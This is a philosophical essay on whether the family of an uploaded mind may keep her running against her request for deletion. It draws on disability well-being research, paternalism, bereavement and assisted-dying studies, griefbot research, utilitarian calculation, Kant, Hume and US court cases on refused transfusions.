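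Studies of people with other disabilities have found similar results. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders expect much worse. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives assume. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of the emergency staff in the study thought they would rate theirs that highly in the same condition. The campaign group Not Dead Yet, which opposes assisted suicide, compiled Gill's list of findings, so the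 list may leave out less encouraging ones.

This evidence supports making a new upload wait. Bruno and colleagues recommend that recently paralysed patients who ask to die should first have time for their well-being to settle, which may take up to a year. They also found that unhappiness was associated with anxiety and with dissatisfaction with mobility and recreation, all of which carers can try to improve. Marta's family and the company could likewise treat any anxiety, give her more places to go and let her meet people outside the family. If she had asked for deletion in her first month, they would have been right to ask her to wait.

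Marta had been an upload for six years when she first asked to be shut down. In these studies, the mistake was made by outsiders, who thought a life was not worth living when many of the people living it disagreed. Marta's family are the outsiders here. They think her life is good and that she is wrong to disagree, so the studies are a reason for them to trust her judgement over their own. An average also can't show what Marta's own life is like. More than a quarter of the patients in the French survey were unhappy, half of them at −4 or worse, and she may be more like them than like the majority.

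In the same survey, only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. This is a problem for anyone who infers from Marta's good days that she ought to want more of them. Bruno and colleagues concede that the result makes the reported happiness harder to interpret, and perhaps some of these patients were less happy than they said. But a person can also enjoy her life without wanting other people to prolong it, and that may be true of Marta.

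### What a delay costs a fast mind

How long a waiting period lasts for Marta depends on how fast she runs. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, the time she experiences is clock time multiplied by running speed, so a two-year delay would last 20 years for the fast Marta, who runs at ten times normal speed. Even the one-year wait that might suit a newly paralysed patient would last ten years for her. If the wait is meant to give her a year to adapt, the company should wait a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

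Some reasons for waiting do depend on calendar time. If engineers need two years to develop a repair, running Marta faster won't help them finish sooner. In that case, the company should offer to slow her down. At a tenth of normal speed, she would experience the two years as about ten weeks.

If the fast Marta's days are pleasant, a two-year delay gives her 20 years of pleasure, which a hedonist might count as a reason for the delay. But if the family has misjudged her, she endures 20 years of a life she cannot bear. The family would therefore need much more confidence to impose the delay on her than on someone running at normal speed.

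### Overruling a choice she understands

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes with a dangerous choice only if it is not really voluntary, or until it is clear whether it is. Mill's example in *On Liberty* is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Mill thought he should be free to cross once he understands the danger, but a hard paternalist would be willing to stop him even then.

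Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected the hard kind. Soft paternalism justifies testing Marta's capacity, looking for faults and asking her to wait for a limited time. If she passes the tests and still wants deletion, her family needs hard paternalism to justify keeping her running.

Hard paternalism is sometimes defensible. Many countries require motorcyclists to wear helmets even if they understand the risk. Sarah Conly defends such laws in *Against Autonomy* (2013) because people often choose poor means to their own goals. A motorcyclist who wants to live a long time may be grateful for the rule. But Marta's family is overruling her goal itself. A helmet law also leaves the rider free to run the rest of his life, whereas hosting Marta against her will decides whether she has any further life at all.

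The family's best remaining argument is that deletion is irreversible, whereas Marta may one day be glad that they kept her running. That is a good reason to wait for a while, but it would be just as true on every later day, so if it were decisive, no upload could ever be allowed to die. If eighteen months of reflection have not changed her mind, another eighteen are less likely to, but they would take up just as much of her life. Even if she did become glad, that would not prove her family was right to force her, since people adapt to many things that nobody should have done to them.

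Suppose that Marta's days are pleasant. A hedonist would say that keeping her running harms her only so far as she resents it. But Nagel argues in his essay that a man suffers a misfortune if his friends betray him behind his back, even if he never finds out. He says the same of an intelligent adult whom a brain injury leaves with the mind of a contented infant. If a harm need not feel bad, losing control over whether her life continues can harm Marta even on a pleasant day. The family could reply that only pleasure and pain matter, but they would then have to give up the claim that love and knowledge are good for Marta apart from the pleasure they bring.

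Marta's family might grant that keeping her running against her wishes harms her, but argue that a century of good life outweighs the harm. Perhaps it would, but people can wrong someone even if they leave her better off overall. Bradley and Saad quote an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once helped her get a large pay rise. Similarly, a surgeon who cures a competent patient by operating against her refusal still wrongs her. Marta's family would wrong her too, even if she enjoyed every day they forced on her.

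## What do relatives lose, and does keeping the mind running help them?

Marta's husband might admit that he wants her to stay for his own sake. He has already been through her death once, and since then he has talked to her every day for seven and a half years. If the company deletes her, he will lose her again, this time by her own choice. Whether his grief gives him any claim over her depends partly on how bad that loss would be and whether keeping her running would spare him from it.

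### What the family would lose

When Marta died, her family could no longer touch her or eat with her, but the upload let them talk with her again. In *Communing with the dead online*, Krueger and Osler use "habits of intimacy" to mean the ways people who are close talk over their day, steady each other's emotions and spend time together. They point out that a bereaved person has often lost the person who would have helped them cope. Marta's husband is luckier in this respect, because she can help him prepare before her shutdown.

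Besides facing grief, he may depend on Marta, for instance if she is the only person he confides in or if she reminds him to take his pills. He can reduce that dependence while she is still there, by finding other company and asking his children to take over the reminders, but he can't so easily grieve in advance.

Marta's husband may also feel guilty. A man whose wife dies of cancer has usually done nothing to end her life, but he might have to cancel a contract and could come to think he killed her. If a court makes the decision and an engineer carries it out, he has less reason to blame himself. Refusing her may also make him feel guilty, since he has listened to her ask for eighteen months.

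The feeling of rejection may be harder to deal with. Someone dying of cancer has no choice about leaving her family, but Marta could stay and would rather not. Her husband may conclude that he was not enough to live for. He may be wrong, because a person can love her husband and still have had enough of living. But even if she is kept running, he will still know that she asked to be shut down.

### How often grief becomes disabling

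Most bereaved people recover without treatment, but some develop prolonged grief disorder. They yearn for the dead person or are preoccupied with them, and they also have emotional pain, a disturbed sense of identity, a loss of meaning and difficulty functioning (Killikelly, Smith and colleagues, *Prolonged grief disorder*, 2025). Doctors can diagnose it from six months after the death under the international criteria, and from a year under the American ones.

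Lundorff, Holmgren and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of prolonged grief disorder in adult bereavement*, pooled 14 studies of adults who had lost someone to a non-violent death. They estimated that 9.8% had prolonged grief disorder, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8% to 14%. The combined sample was 8,035 people, according to *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*. Studies with older participants found higher rates, so Marta's husband may be at higher risk. But the studies used very different methods. Only half drew random samples from registers, and few checked whether non-respondents differed from respondents.

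The true figure may be lower. Eisma (2025) argues in *Prevalence rates of prolonged grief disorder are overestimated* that published rates are too high. *Operationalization, implications and correlates of the cultural deviance criterion* examined 425 Danish widows and widowers and 159 of their adult children, the same relations as in Marta's family, four years after the death. Fewer than 2% probably had the disorder by the American criteria. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because grief usually eases. Lundorff, Johannsen and O'Connor (2021) found in *Time elapsed since loss or grief persistency* that the rate fell from 18.9% six months after a loss to 13.4% at eleven months. Only about 10% met the criteria both times.

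If each of Marta's three relatives had an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them developed the disorder would be 27%. At the Danish rate of 1.7%, the chance that at least one still had it after four years would be 5%. Most likely, all three would grieve and recover. However, these rates come from people who had lost someone once, and nobody has been able to study what it is like to lose the same person again.

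### Deaths that people choose

Marta's choice could make the loss easier or harder to bear. *Effects of euthanasia on the bereaved family and friends* (Swarte, van der Lee and colleagues, 2003) compared 189 relatives and friends of Dutch cancer patients who had died by euthanasia with 316 relatives and friends of similar patients who had died naturally. The patients, 58 in the euthanasia group and 114 in the other, died between 1992 and 1999, according to HealthDay. After adjustment for other differences, the people bereaved by euthanasia scored 5.29 points lower on a measure of traumatic grief. They also reported less current grief and fewer post-traumatic reactions.

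*The involvement of family in the Dutch practice of euthanasia*, a review of research on families, points out that the euthanasia group in this comparison had more friends and cousins, while the other group had more partners and close blood relatives, who would probably grieve more in any case. The review also cites a study of people who had lost someone to AIDS, which found no significant difference in depression between euthanasia and natural death. Swarte's result therefore gives better support to the claim that euthanasia does not worsen grief than to the claim that it eases grief.

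Research on suicide is much more worrying. *Bereavement by suicide as a risk factor for suicide attempt* (Pitman, Osborn and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 3,432 staff and students aged 18 to 40 at 37 British universities and colleges, all of whom had suddenly lost a relative or friend. About 9% of those bereaved by suicide had since attempted suicide, compared with about 5% of those bereaved by sudden natural death. After adjustment, the odds were 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.42). The researchers found no significant difference between people bereaved by suicide and people bereaved by other sudden unnatural deaths, such as road accidents.

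They also asked people how stigmatised they had felt since the death, for example because friends avoided them. When they adjusted for the answers, the odds ratio fell to 1.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Other people's reactions may therefore explain much of the extra risk. A survey carried out at one time cannot prove this, because people in despair may also be quicker to feel shunned. Only about 5,000 of the 660,000 people on the mailing lists responded, and four-fifths of the final sample were women. *Suicide bereavement in the UK* (McDonnell, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger British survey of 7,158 people, which had no comparison group. It found that suicide had had a major impact on 77% of them and that half linked mental or physical health problems to it.

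The Dutch and British results are compatible, although they point in different directions. Swarte and colleagues compared two groups of people who knew that a cancer patient was dying. Pitman and colleagues counted only deaths that nobody could have predicted, which would exclude euthanasia on an agreed date. Many of the people bereaved by suicide also had to face other people's embarrassment. So how the death happened may matter at least as much as whether someone chose it.

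Swarte's team suggested that relatives coped better after euthanasia because they had time to prepare, talk about the death and say goodbye. Some people bereaved by suicide think this would have helped them. One participant in the German study *What do suicide loss survivors think of physician-assisted suicide* wished she could have spoken to her sister one last time. Another said knowing the pain of suicide would make her reject assisted dying for anyone close to her. These answers show what people missed, but not how much a farewell would have reduced their grief.

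*I lost so much more than my partner* compared bereaved partners of Dutch psychiatric patients, 12 after an assisted death and 15 after a suicide. Grief was less severe after assisted dying. People in both groups said that others rarely understood how much their partner had suffered and sometimes expected them to justify the death. After an assisted death, doctors' approval of the request helped outsiders accept that the suffering had been unbearable and incurable. The sample is very small, and couples who get through a long approval process may differ from those who do not.

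Assisted dying is still hard on families. *Relatives in the context of assisted dying*, a German review, describes a study by its own authors in which nearly half of the relatives had mild depressive symptoms and almost a third had moderate ones. About half were anxious about the assisted suicide. Some were still waiting for the death, so the figures reflect dread as well as grief. The review also cites an American study of 95 relatives after an assisted death, where 11% had a depressive disorder and 2% had prolonged grief disorder.

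Marta's deletion would resemble assisted dying in that her family would know the date, could be with her and say goodbye, and would not come home to find a body. But the Dutch cancer patients were about to die anyway, and their relatives often felt relieved that the suffering was over. In *Navigating life when a loved one's (euthanasia) death is near*, 18 relatives described living with a planned or possible euthanasia while also coping with the patient's serious cancer. Marta has no such illness, so her relatives will have less reason to feel relieved and more reason to ask why she would not stay, as people do after a suicide.

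The 12 Dutch partners are therefore the closest match for Marta's family, but they could tell their friends that a doctor had found the suffering incurable. A court ruling would show that Marta was competent, not that she was suffering, so it might protect her family less well from awkward questions. All these studies surveyed adults, so they are a poor guide to the variant in which Marta has a young child.

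The family can influence how the death happens. If they use the waiting period to talk to her, they will probably have the kind of farewell that many Dutch families describe. The warning may do them little good if they spend that time fighting her in court.

### A bond with someone who is still there

Psychologists used to think mourners had to let go of the dead. Krueger and Osler trace this idea to Freud, who thought a healthy mourner gradually detaches from the dead person and becomes free to form new attachments. In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that many people keep a relationship with the dead and change it over time. A widow might still take the walk she used to take with her husband, and ask herself on the way what he would have advised.

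The theory of continuing bonds describes what Marta's family could have after her deletion better than what they have now. The widow on her walk knows that her husband is dead, and she can decide how large a part he still plays in her life. Marta still replies to her relatives, makes plans and disagrees with them about whether she should exist. They could keep a bond with her after she was gone, without needing a computer, so anyone who cites the theory as a reason to keep her running has misunderstood it.

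The family therapist Pauline Boss uses the term "ambiguous loss" for losses that remain unclear. A soldier missing in action is physically absent, but his family may still expect him to return. A father with advanced dementia is physically present, but the man his children knew seems to be gone. Boss argues that such families can get stuck because they do not know whether to mourn or to wait.

Marta's case does not quite match either example, because her body is gone and her mind is still there. If her husband doubts that the upload is his wife, he has an ambiguous loss, since he can't tell whether she died seven and a half years ago. If he is sure that it is her, he knows that she is present but not how long she will stay, and his position is more like that of a man whose wife has asked for a divorce.

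The case of the Marta who runs at ten times normal speed is more like that of the father with dementia, although nothing is wrong with her mind. She has lived through 75 years since her death, so her family may be holding on to someone they hardly know any more.

### What griefbot users report

So far, only people who use griefbots have received what seem like replies from their dead through a computer. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month. Twenty were women, nobody was over 40, and most had lost a parent or grandparent. One user called the bot a crutch that could support her for a moment. Several valued being able to talk at any hour without exhausting their friends or being told to move on.

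One woman felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the bot, she felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, although she knew it was not real. Marta's husband could get something better than imagined forgiveness, because Marta can tell him herself, before she is gone, that she does not blame him for letting her go.

Users also worried about becoming dependent. One was afraid of growing attached to the program and then being hurt again when he remembered what it was. The bot's mistakes often broke the illusion. Some people corrected it; one woman told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others made excuses for it; one man put its forgetfulness down to his uncle's age.

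Li and Lan recruited their participants from social media groups that discuss digital mourning, and excluded anyone who had given up griefbots within a month. The interviews therefore show what some users value, but not whether griefbots help people recover. Li and Lan call for clinical research on the long-term effects.

Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, think that the effect depends on how people use the bot. Some use it to avoid facing the permanence of the loss, while others use it to examine what the dead person meant to them and come to terms with the death. The paper draws on ten press reports about real users and 15 interviews with people who imagined using a bot in 2040, so it can show that both patterns are possible but not how common each is.

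In one of the press reports, the journalist Lottie Hayton describes making griefbots of her dead parents. For a moment she felt as if her father were in the room. Later she felt depressed that she had spent so much time on a feeble approximation of him, and she gave up the bots to concentrate on her friends.

Griefbots may also change what people remember. *The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a woman in the Fudan study who showed a photograph to a bot imitating her grandmother. The bot produced a story about a windy day and a scarf, and she could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the bot had made it up. The article also describes a November 2026 paper by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward, who calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion". Ward argues that a bot makes true and invented statements in the same familiar voice, so the true ones make the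 invented ones believable. She thinks better design could reduce the risk.

Ward's argument is philosophical, but the mechanism has some experimental support. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped small errors into its conversations. Users formed more false memories and remembered less correct information. The researchers planted the errors deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary griefbot would have this effect.

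If Marta's emulation is accurate, she has real memories and would not mislead her family in this way. Their memories of her could still change, because the longer they refuse her request, the more of what they remember will be arguments about whether she may die.

### Whether an imitation replaces the dead

Krueger and Osler discuss a broader worry about griefbots, held by the philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben. Buben distinguishes recollection from replacement. People who look at a photograph of a dead friend remain aware that he is gone, but people who talk to an avatar of him may be trying to carry on as if they had lost nothing.

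Stokes thinks that this wrongs the dead by using them as a means to comfort the living, and that it implies the mourner never loved a particular person, only whoever or whatever could play a certain part in her life. He compares it to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Cholbi, Krueger and Osler also worry that if a machine took the dead person's place, people would lose the chance to learn who they are through grieving.

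Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, but they doubt that most users want to do it. A griefbot offers only what they call "thin reciprocity". A widow can tell it about her day, but she knows it has had no day to tell her about. They think she is playing a kind of make-believe, much as people hold imaginary conversations with the dead. Because the imitation is so incomplete, it nudges her to accept that the relationship has changed. They admit that a company has a financial motive to build bots that prolong grief, since it earns more from users who keep coming back.

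Their reply works fairly well for today's griefbots, but it fails for Marta. She has a day of her own, and she can surprise her family, contradict them and refuse to talk. Her husband doesn't have to pretend, and nothing about her prompts him to accept that the woman he married is gone. If the upload is that woman, he has replaced nobody and had no final loss to accept. But she may be someone new, in which case he has replaced his wife more completely than any griefbot could and may never have mourned her.

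Griefbot research also leaves out the central fact of Marta's case, which is that the uploaded mind has asked to be shut down. A griefbot has no wish to leave, so its users can take comfort from it without holding anyone against their will. Studies of griefbots therefore can't show how comforting it is to talk every evening to someone who has made that request.

### Whether holding on relieves grief or postpones it

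As long as Marta runs, her relatives are spared the grief that deleting her would cause. Her husband might never feel it. If he is about her age, he is now in his late seventies and will probably die before the hosting ends. Her children could also keep paying for the hosting until they die. Because these three might never have to face the loss, the usual warning that people must do so sooner or later does not settle whether to keep her running.

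But they cannot count on that. The money could run out, the company could fail, or a court could free her. If the servers stopped without warning, the family would lose her with no farewell, a loss much more like the deaths Pitman and colleagues studied than those Swarte and colleagues studied. Her relatives would also have grown more dependent on her over the extra years.

In the meantime, keeping the mind running does little for the family's other troubles. Marta's husband would feel guilty about keeping her instead of about letting her go, and every day he would face her wish to be shut down. An upload who had stopped asking might be good company for decades, but one who is still asking after eighteen months will probably distress relatives as well as comfort them, though nobody has measured which effect is larger.

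A limited delay has better support. It would give the family time to find other company, settle their quarrels with Marta and hear from her that they are not to blame. They have already had eighteen months' warning, more than most bereaved families get, but have spent it trying to change her mind. Agreeing on a shutdown date a few months away would probably help them cope with their grief better than several more years of refusing to discuss one.

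## Can the relatives' needs justify keeping the mind running?

Even if keeping Marta running helped her family a great deal, they would still have to show that they may do it. Their needs might support any of three claims: that Marta has a reason to stay, that she has a duty to stay, or that other people may force her to stay. Suppose a man recovering from an operation asks his sister to put off moving abroad. His wish gives her a reason to wait, though she may have better reasons to go. If she has agreed to nurse him, she has a duty to wait, and she wrongs him by leaving. Even then, he may not force her to stay by hiding her passport.

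Marta has a reason to stay, because three people love her and will grieve for her. But her relatives have gone beyond asking her to stay. They are preventing her from leaving, as if they had hidden her passport, so they have to justify using force.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. On the simplest version of this view, forcing Marta to keep running needs no special defence. Her family should keep her running if that produces more well-being than shutting her down.

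The total can be written as:

total = (*n* × *G*) − (*s* × *L* × *T*)

Here *n* is the number of relatives, *G* is what each of them gains over the whole period, *s* is Marta's running speed, *L* is her loss for each year she experiences, and *T* is the number of calendar years. Nobody knows the real values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that each unwilling year costs Marta 5 points on a common scale of well-being, and that her presence is worth 3 points to each relative in the first year. If it stays worth 3 points a year, three relatives gain 30 points each over ten years, while Marta, running at normal speed, loses 50. The total is 90 − 50 = +40, so the family should keep her running.

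However, part of what the relatives gain each year is the grief they avoid. If the mind had been shut down when it asked, their grief would usually have eased with time, so this part of the gain shrinks over the years.

| How fast each relative's yearly gain shrinks | Gain per relative over ten years | Total with three relatives | Relatives needed for a positive total | Relatives needed if Marta runs ten times as fast |
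|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30 | +40 | 2 | 17 |
| By a fifth each year | about 13 | about −10 | 4 | 38 |
| By half each year | about 6 | about −32 | 9 | 84 |

The first row fits a husband who would miss Marta's conversation as much in the tenth year as in the first. The last row fits someone who would recover quickly, as most bereaved people do. Even the last row overstates the benefit to the family if they will lose Marta when the ten years are up. A relative whose grief halves every year saves about 6 points by keeping her and then loses about 6 after she has gone. Unless the relative dies first, keeping her just postpones the grief, and the only benefit is the pleasure of her company in the meantime.

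Marta's own gain or loss affects the total most. If hedonism is true and her days are pleasant, her yearly loss becomes a gain. The total is then positive even if she has no relatives, and running her faster makes it larger. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "super-beneficiaries" for digital minds whose interests are stronger than any human's. The fast Marta is close to being one, because she has ten times as much at stake in each calendar year as anyone who loves her. A utilitarian who counts all of her experience will rarely find that the family's feelings determine whether she should be kept running.

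If grief never faded, Marta's freedom to be shut down would depend on how many people were fond of her. An upload could be shut down if it had one devoted relative but not if it had two. If Marta were a famous singer with 100,000 admirers, and each gained a thousandth of a point a year from knowing she still existed, their 100 points would outweigh her 5.

Many philosophers think the reasoning has gone wrong by this stage. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. One person may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but when Marta loses and her admirers gain, no one person gets both the loss and the gain. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match and suffering painful electric shocks. His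 colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

This defeats the claim of the singer's admirers, but Marta's husband stands to lose much more than a football match. If her relatives' claims have to be compared with hers one at a time, the person with the most to lose prevails. On the invented figures that is Marta, who loses 5 points a year while no relative gains more than 3. If losing her would destroy her husband's life and staying would only bore her, the comparison would favour him. Refusing to add up benefits therefore prevents many smaller claims from outweighing Marta's, but a single relative's larger claim still could.

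Rule utilitarians give her firmer protection. They judge an act by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. A rule that let relatives keep an upload running whenever they gained more than it lost would leave that judgment to the relatives, who stand to gain. It would also frighten people considering being uploaded, and it would give families less reason to improve an upload's life, since the upload could not leave. A rule that released competent uploads after a waiting period would avoid these problems, though some families would suffer more grief.

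Critics object that a rule utilitarian should add an exception wherever breaking the rule would do more good, until following the rule leads to the same choices as adding up the good and harm in each case. Brad Hooker replies in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that people have to be able to learn the rules and rely on one another to keep them, and a long list of exceptions would prevent this. His reply is reasonable, but people could easily learn a single exception for parents of young children.

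### Whether Marta owes it to her family to stay

Doctors and judges usually treat a competent patient's decision as hers alone. Hardwig (1990), in *What About the Family?*, objects that this ignores the legitimate interests of relatives, even though a medical decision can change their lives as much as the patient's. He thinks that belonging to a family means deciding with everyone in mind, and that equal interests deserve equal weight, whether they are the patient's or a relative's. Hyun (2003), in *Conceptions of Family-Centered Medical Decisionmaking and Their Difficulties*, describes a wider group of critics who similarly complain that patients are free to neglect the drastic effects of their choices on their families.

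Hardwig is surely right that Marta should not tell her children that her deletion is none of their business. She ought to listen to them, and to change when or how it happens if that would help them. But giving their interests equal weight does not mean giving them priority. Equal weighing could easily favour Marta, because the children will probably grieve and recover, whereas she is deciding about all the time she has left.

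In *Is There a Duty to Die?* (1997), Hardwig argues that medicine can keep people alive long after they can no longer look after themselves, and that someone whose care is ruining her family may have a duty to die. If the hosting bill were bankrupting Marta's children, the same reasoning could require her to accept deletion when she wanted to live. Critics of Hardwig answer that relatives can limit the care they give without the patient having a duty to die. If Marta's family accepts this answer, then to be consistent they must also accept that they can ask for her company without her having a duty to stay alive for them.

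An older tradition holds that suicide wrongs other people. Aristotle thought that a man who kills himself treats his city unjustly. Thomas Aquinas argued that each person is part of a community, and so injures it by killing himself. David Hume answered in his essay *Of Suicide*, published in 1777 after his death, that someone who ends his life does society no harm but only stops doing it good, which is an injury of the lowest kind, if it is one at all. He added that people owe society something because they receive benefits from it, and they stop receiving them once they withdraw. Even if the obligation lasted, he argued, nobody would have to accept great harm to herself for a small good to others.

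Hume's point about withdrawal is the weakest of these, because a man cannot cancel his debts by leaving town. If Marta already owed her family something specific, deletion would leave it unpaid. The other two points answer most of the objections her adult children could raise. They are independent and probably middle-aged, she finished bringing them up decades ago, and by leaving she stops doing them good.

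Her relatives might say she does owe them a debt, because they have paid for her computers for more than seven years. Perhaps she owes them gratitude, especially if she asked for the upload and they made sacrifices to afford it. But people usually express gratitude with thanks, consideration and help in return, and someone who gives a present does not gain the right to choose what he gets back. If the money was a loan, repaying it would settle the matter. If it was a fee, it went to the company and gives the family a claim to hosting services but no claim on Marta.

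Marta's relatives have also spent the past eighteen months paying for something she has asked them to stop. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day. He argues that a man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, because he never agreed to the scheme. Marta has a stronger case than he does, since she objected out loud and did not enjoy the benefit. Her husband also cannot treat her company as work she does in exchange for her keep. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use a digital mind for work without its informed consent, if it is capable of consenting.

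Hume's reply is much less convincing if the child is still six when Marta, uploaded at 38, asks for deletion. A parent owes her child care because she brought a helpless person into the world, or because she took on the job of raising him, and not in return for benefits she has received from him. Both reasons apply to Marta if she is the woman who gave birth. If the upload is a new person, the second may still apply, since she has been acting as the child's mother. The good she would stop doing is also not small. She can no longer hug him or cook his dinner, but she can read to him, help with his homework and comfort him when he is frightened.

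Marta therefore does seem to have a duty to this child, but it is less clear what that duty requires. Parents who can't care for their children themselves can often meet their obligations by making sure that someone else does it well, as when they arrange an adoption. Marta would have to help prepare her husband to manage without her and the child to lose her. It would be wrong of her to disappear next week, but the duty does not obviously require her to stay until the child grows up.

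### Parents who refused blood transfusions

American judges have had to decide whether a parent may refuse treatment and leave children behind. Usually the parent is a Jehovah's Witness who believes the Bible forbids her to accept blood. Her doctors expect her to die without a transfusion, and the hospital asks a judge to authorise one, partly for her children's sake.

The decision that helps Marta's family most is *Application of the President and Directors of Georgetown College, Inc* (Wright, 1964). In September 1963 Mrs Jones, a 25-year-old with a seven-month-old child, arrived at a hospital in Washington after losing two-thirds of her blood from a ruptured ulcer. She and her husband refused a transfusion, and a district judge turned down the hospital's request to give her one anyway. The hospital's lawyers then went to J. Skelly Wright, an appeal court judge, who visited her bedside.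 The only reply he could hear was "Against my will." He signed an order allowing the transfusion 80 minutes after the lawyers applied to him. He reasoned that the state does not let parents abandon their children, so it should not allow this "most ultimate of voluntary abandonments". He added that Mrs Jones had a responsibility to the community to care for her infant.

The rest of Wright's opinion is less useful to the family. He thought Mrs Jones was too ill to decide, and he was sure she wanted to live. He expressly put aside the case of someone who has weighed life against death and "found life wanting", which is Marta's case. He also acted alone in an emergency, and most of the other judges on his court disagreed with him when she asked for a rehearing.

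Later courts mostly went the other way. In *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* (Wachtler, 1990), *Norwood Hospital v. Munoz* (Liacos, 1991) and *Matter of Dubreuil* (Barkett, 1993), the highest courts of New York, Massachusetts and Florida each ruled that a trial judge had been wrong to side with the hospital. By then doctors had given blood to Nicoleau and Dubreuil. Munoz recovered without it.

| Patient | Her children | Other people who could care for them |
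|---|---|---|
| Denise Nicoleau, 36, bleeding after a caesarean | a newborn son | her husband and the extended family |
| Yolanda Munoz, 38, with a bleeding ulcer | a son of five | her husband, who worked 16 hours a day on weekdays, and his sister and brother-in-law |
| Patricia Dubreuil, bleeding after a caesarean | a newborn and three others aged 4, 6 and 12 | her estranged husband, and relatives and friends, according to her |

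Wachtler gave the patient the broadest protection. He found nothing in New York law that made the right to refuse treatment depend on having no children. The state allows parents to do dangerous things that could leave their children orphans. It also lets them divorce or give up a child for adoption, and it sends them to prison even though their families need them. Two of the seven judges agreed with the result but thought this rule too broad. One of them, Hancock, wanted courts to consider how much the family depends on the patient and how her death would affect them.

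The other two courts asked whether anyone would be left to look after the children. Munoz's trial judge had found that she was the main carer, and that her death would leave her son emotionally abandoned. Liacos answered that every child who loses a mother suffers, but that this is not enough to override a competent adult's decision if the father and other relatives are willing to take care of the child. Only compelling evidence of abandonment might be enough. Even the guardian the trial judge had appointed to represent the boy recommended denying the hospital's request.

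Dubreuil's case was harder, because she was separated from her husband and he wanted the doctors to give her blood. Barkett held that Florida law presumes that the surviving parent will take over the children's care, and that the state would need clear and convincing evidence that he would not. She thought that assuming otherwise could reinforce the stereotype that caring for children is a woman's job. The court did not rule out that preventing abandonment might justify treatment in a future case. McDonald, one of two dissenting judges, argued that young children's need for their mother outweighed her right to follow her religion, though he said he would feel less strongly about adolescents.

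None of these decisions gives Marta's adult children a claim. Barkett's opinion mentions the legal scholar Alan Meisel's suggestion that adult offspring might one day assert an interest in a parent's survival, but doesn't adopt it. The six-year-old is in much the same position as Munoz's son, since his father is alive and willing to care for him. An uploaded parent could hardly ever abandon a young child in the sense these courts meant. Software can't bathe a child or collect him from school, so another adult must already be doing it.

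The New York and Massachusetts courts both pointed out that the patient, unlike Marta, did not want to die, and they did not regard her refusal of blood as suicide. Three of the Massachusetts judges agreed with the result only because of Munoz's religious reasons, and objected that the court's reasoning would let people refuse treatment in order to die. They would probably have ruled against Marta. A 1987 New Jersey decision, which Barkett cites, is a little closer to Marta's situation. It allowed a woman with a debilitating disease to have her life support withdrawn, although she would leave a husband and two teenage children.

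Mrs Jones's wish to live also counts against Marta's family. Wright believed that his order gave Mrs Jones the life she wanted without making her consent to something she thought sinful. An order to keep Marta running would give Marta nothing she wants.

### From duty to force

People often have duties that nobody may force them to carry out. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a court in Pittsburgh to order his cousin David Shimp, the only suitable donor anyone had found, to donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible, but he would not order doctors to take the marrow by force. McFall died soon afterwards. If a dying man could not compel his cousin to donate marrow, it is hard to see how Marta's husband could compel her to go on existing to save him from grief.

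Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy offers one explanation of why such compulsion is wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that we must never treat people merely as a means, but always also as ends in themselves. The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary dealings such as taking a taxi. The passenger uses the driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the trip and has his own purposes in making it. Kant's example of forbidden use is a man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. The lender could not possibly agree to what the borrower is really doing. Marta, unlike the lender, understands what is being done, and she has refused to agree to it.

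Her husband's love is real, but she still hasn't agreed to be kept running, so his love doesn't show that he isn't treating her as a mere means. If he says he is keeping her running for her own good, he is returning to the paternalist argument. If he is doing it for his own sake, he is making her whole existence serve his purposes instead of hers, and Kant's objection applies.

Other parts of Kant's ethics are less helpful to Marta. He used the same principle to condemn suicide, arguing that someone who dies to escape her troubles treats herself as a mere means to a tolerable life. He regarded refraining from suicide as a duty to oneself, which others may not enforce. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argued that parents may not abandon a child to chance, because they brought the child into the world without the child's consent, and he held that the law can enforce this duty. A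 Kantian could therefore deny that Marta's husband and adult children may force her to do anything, and still take the six-year-old's claim seriously.

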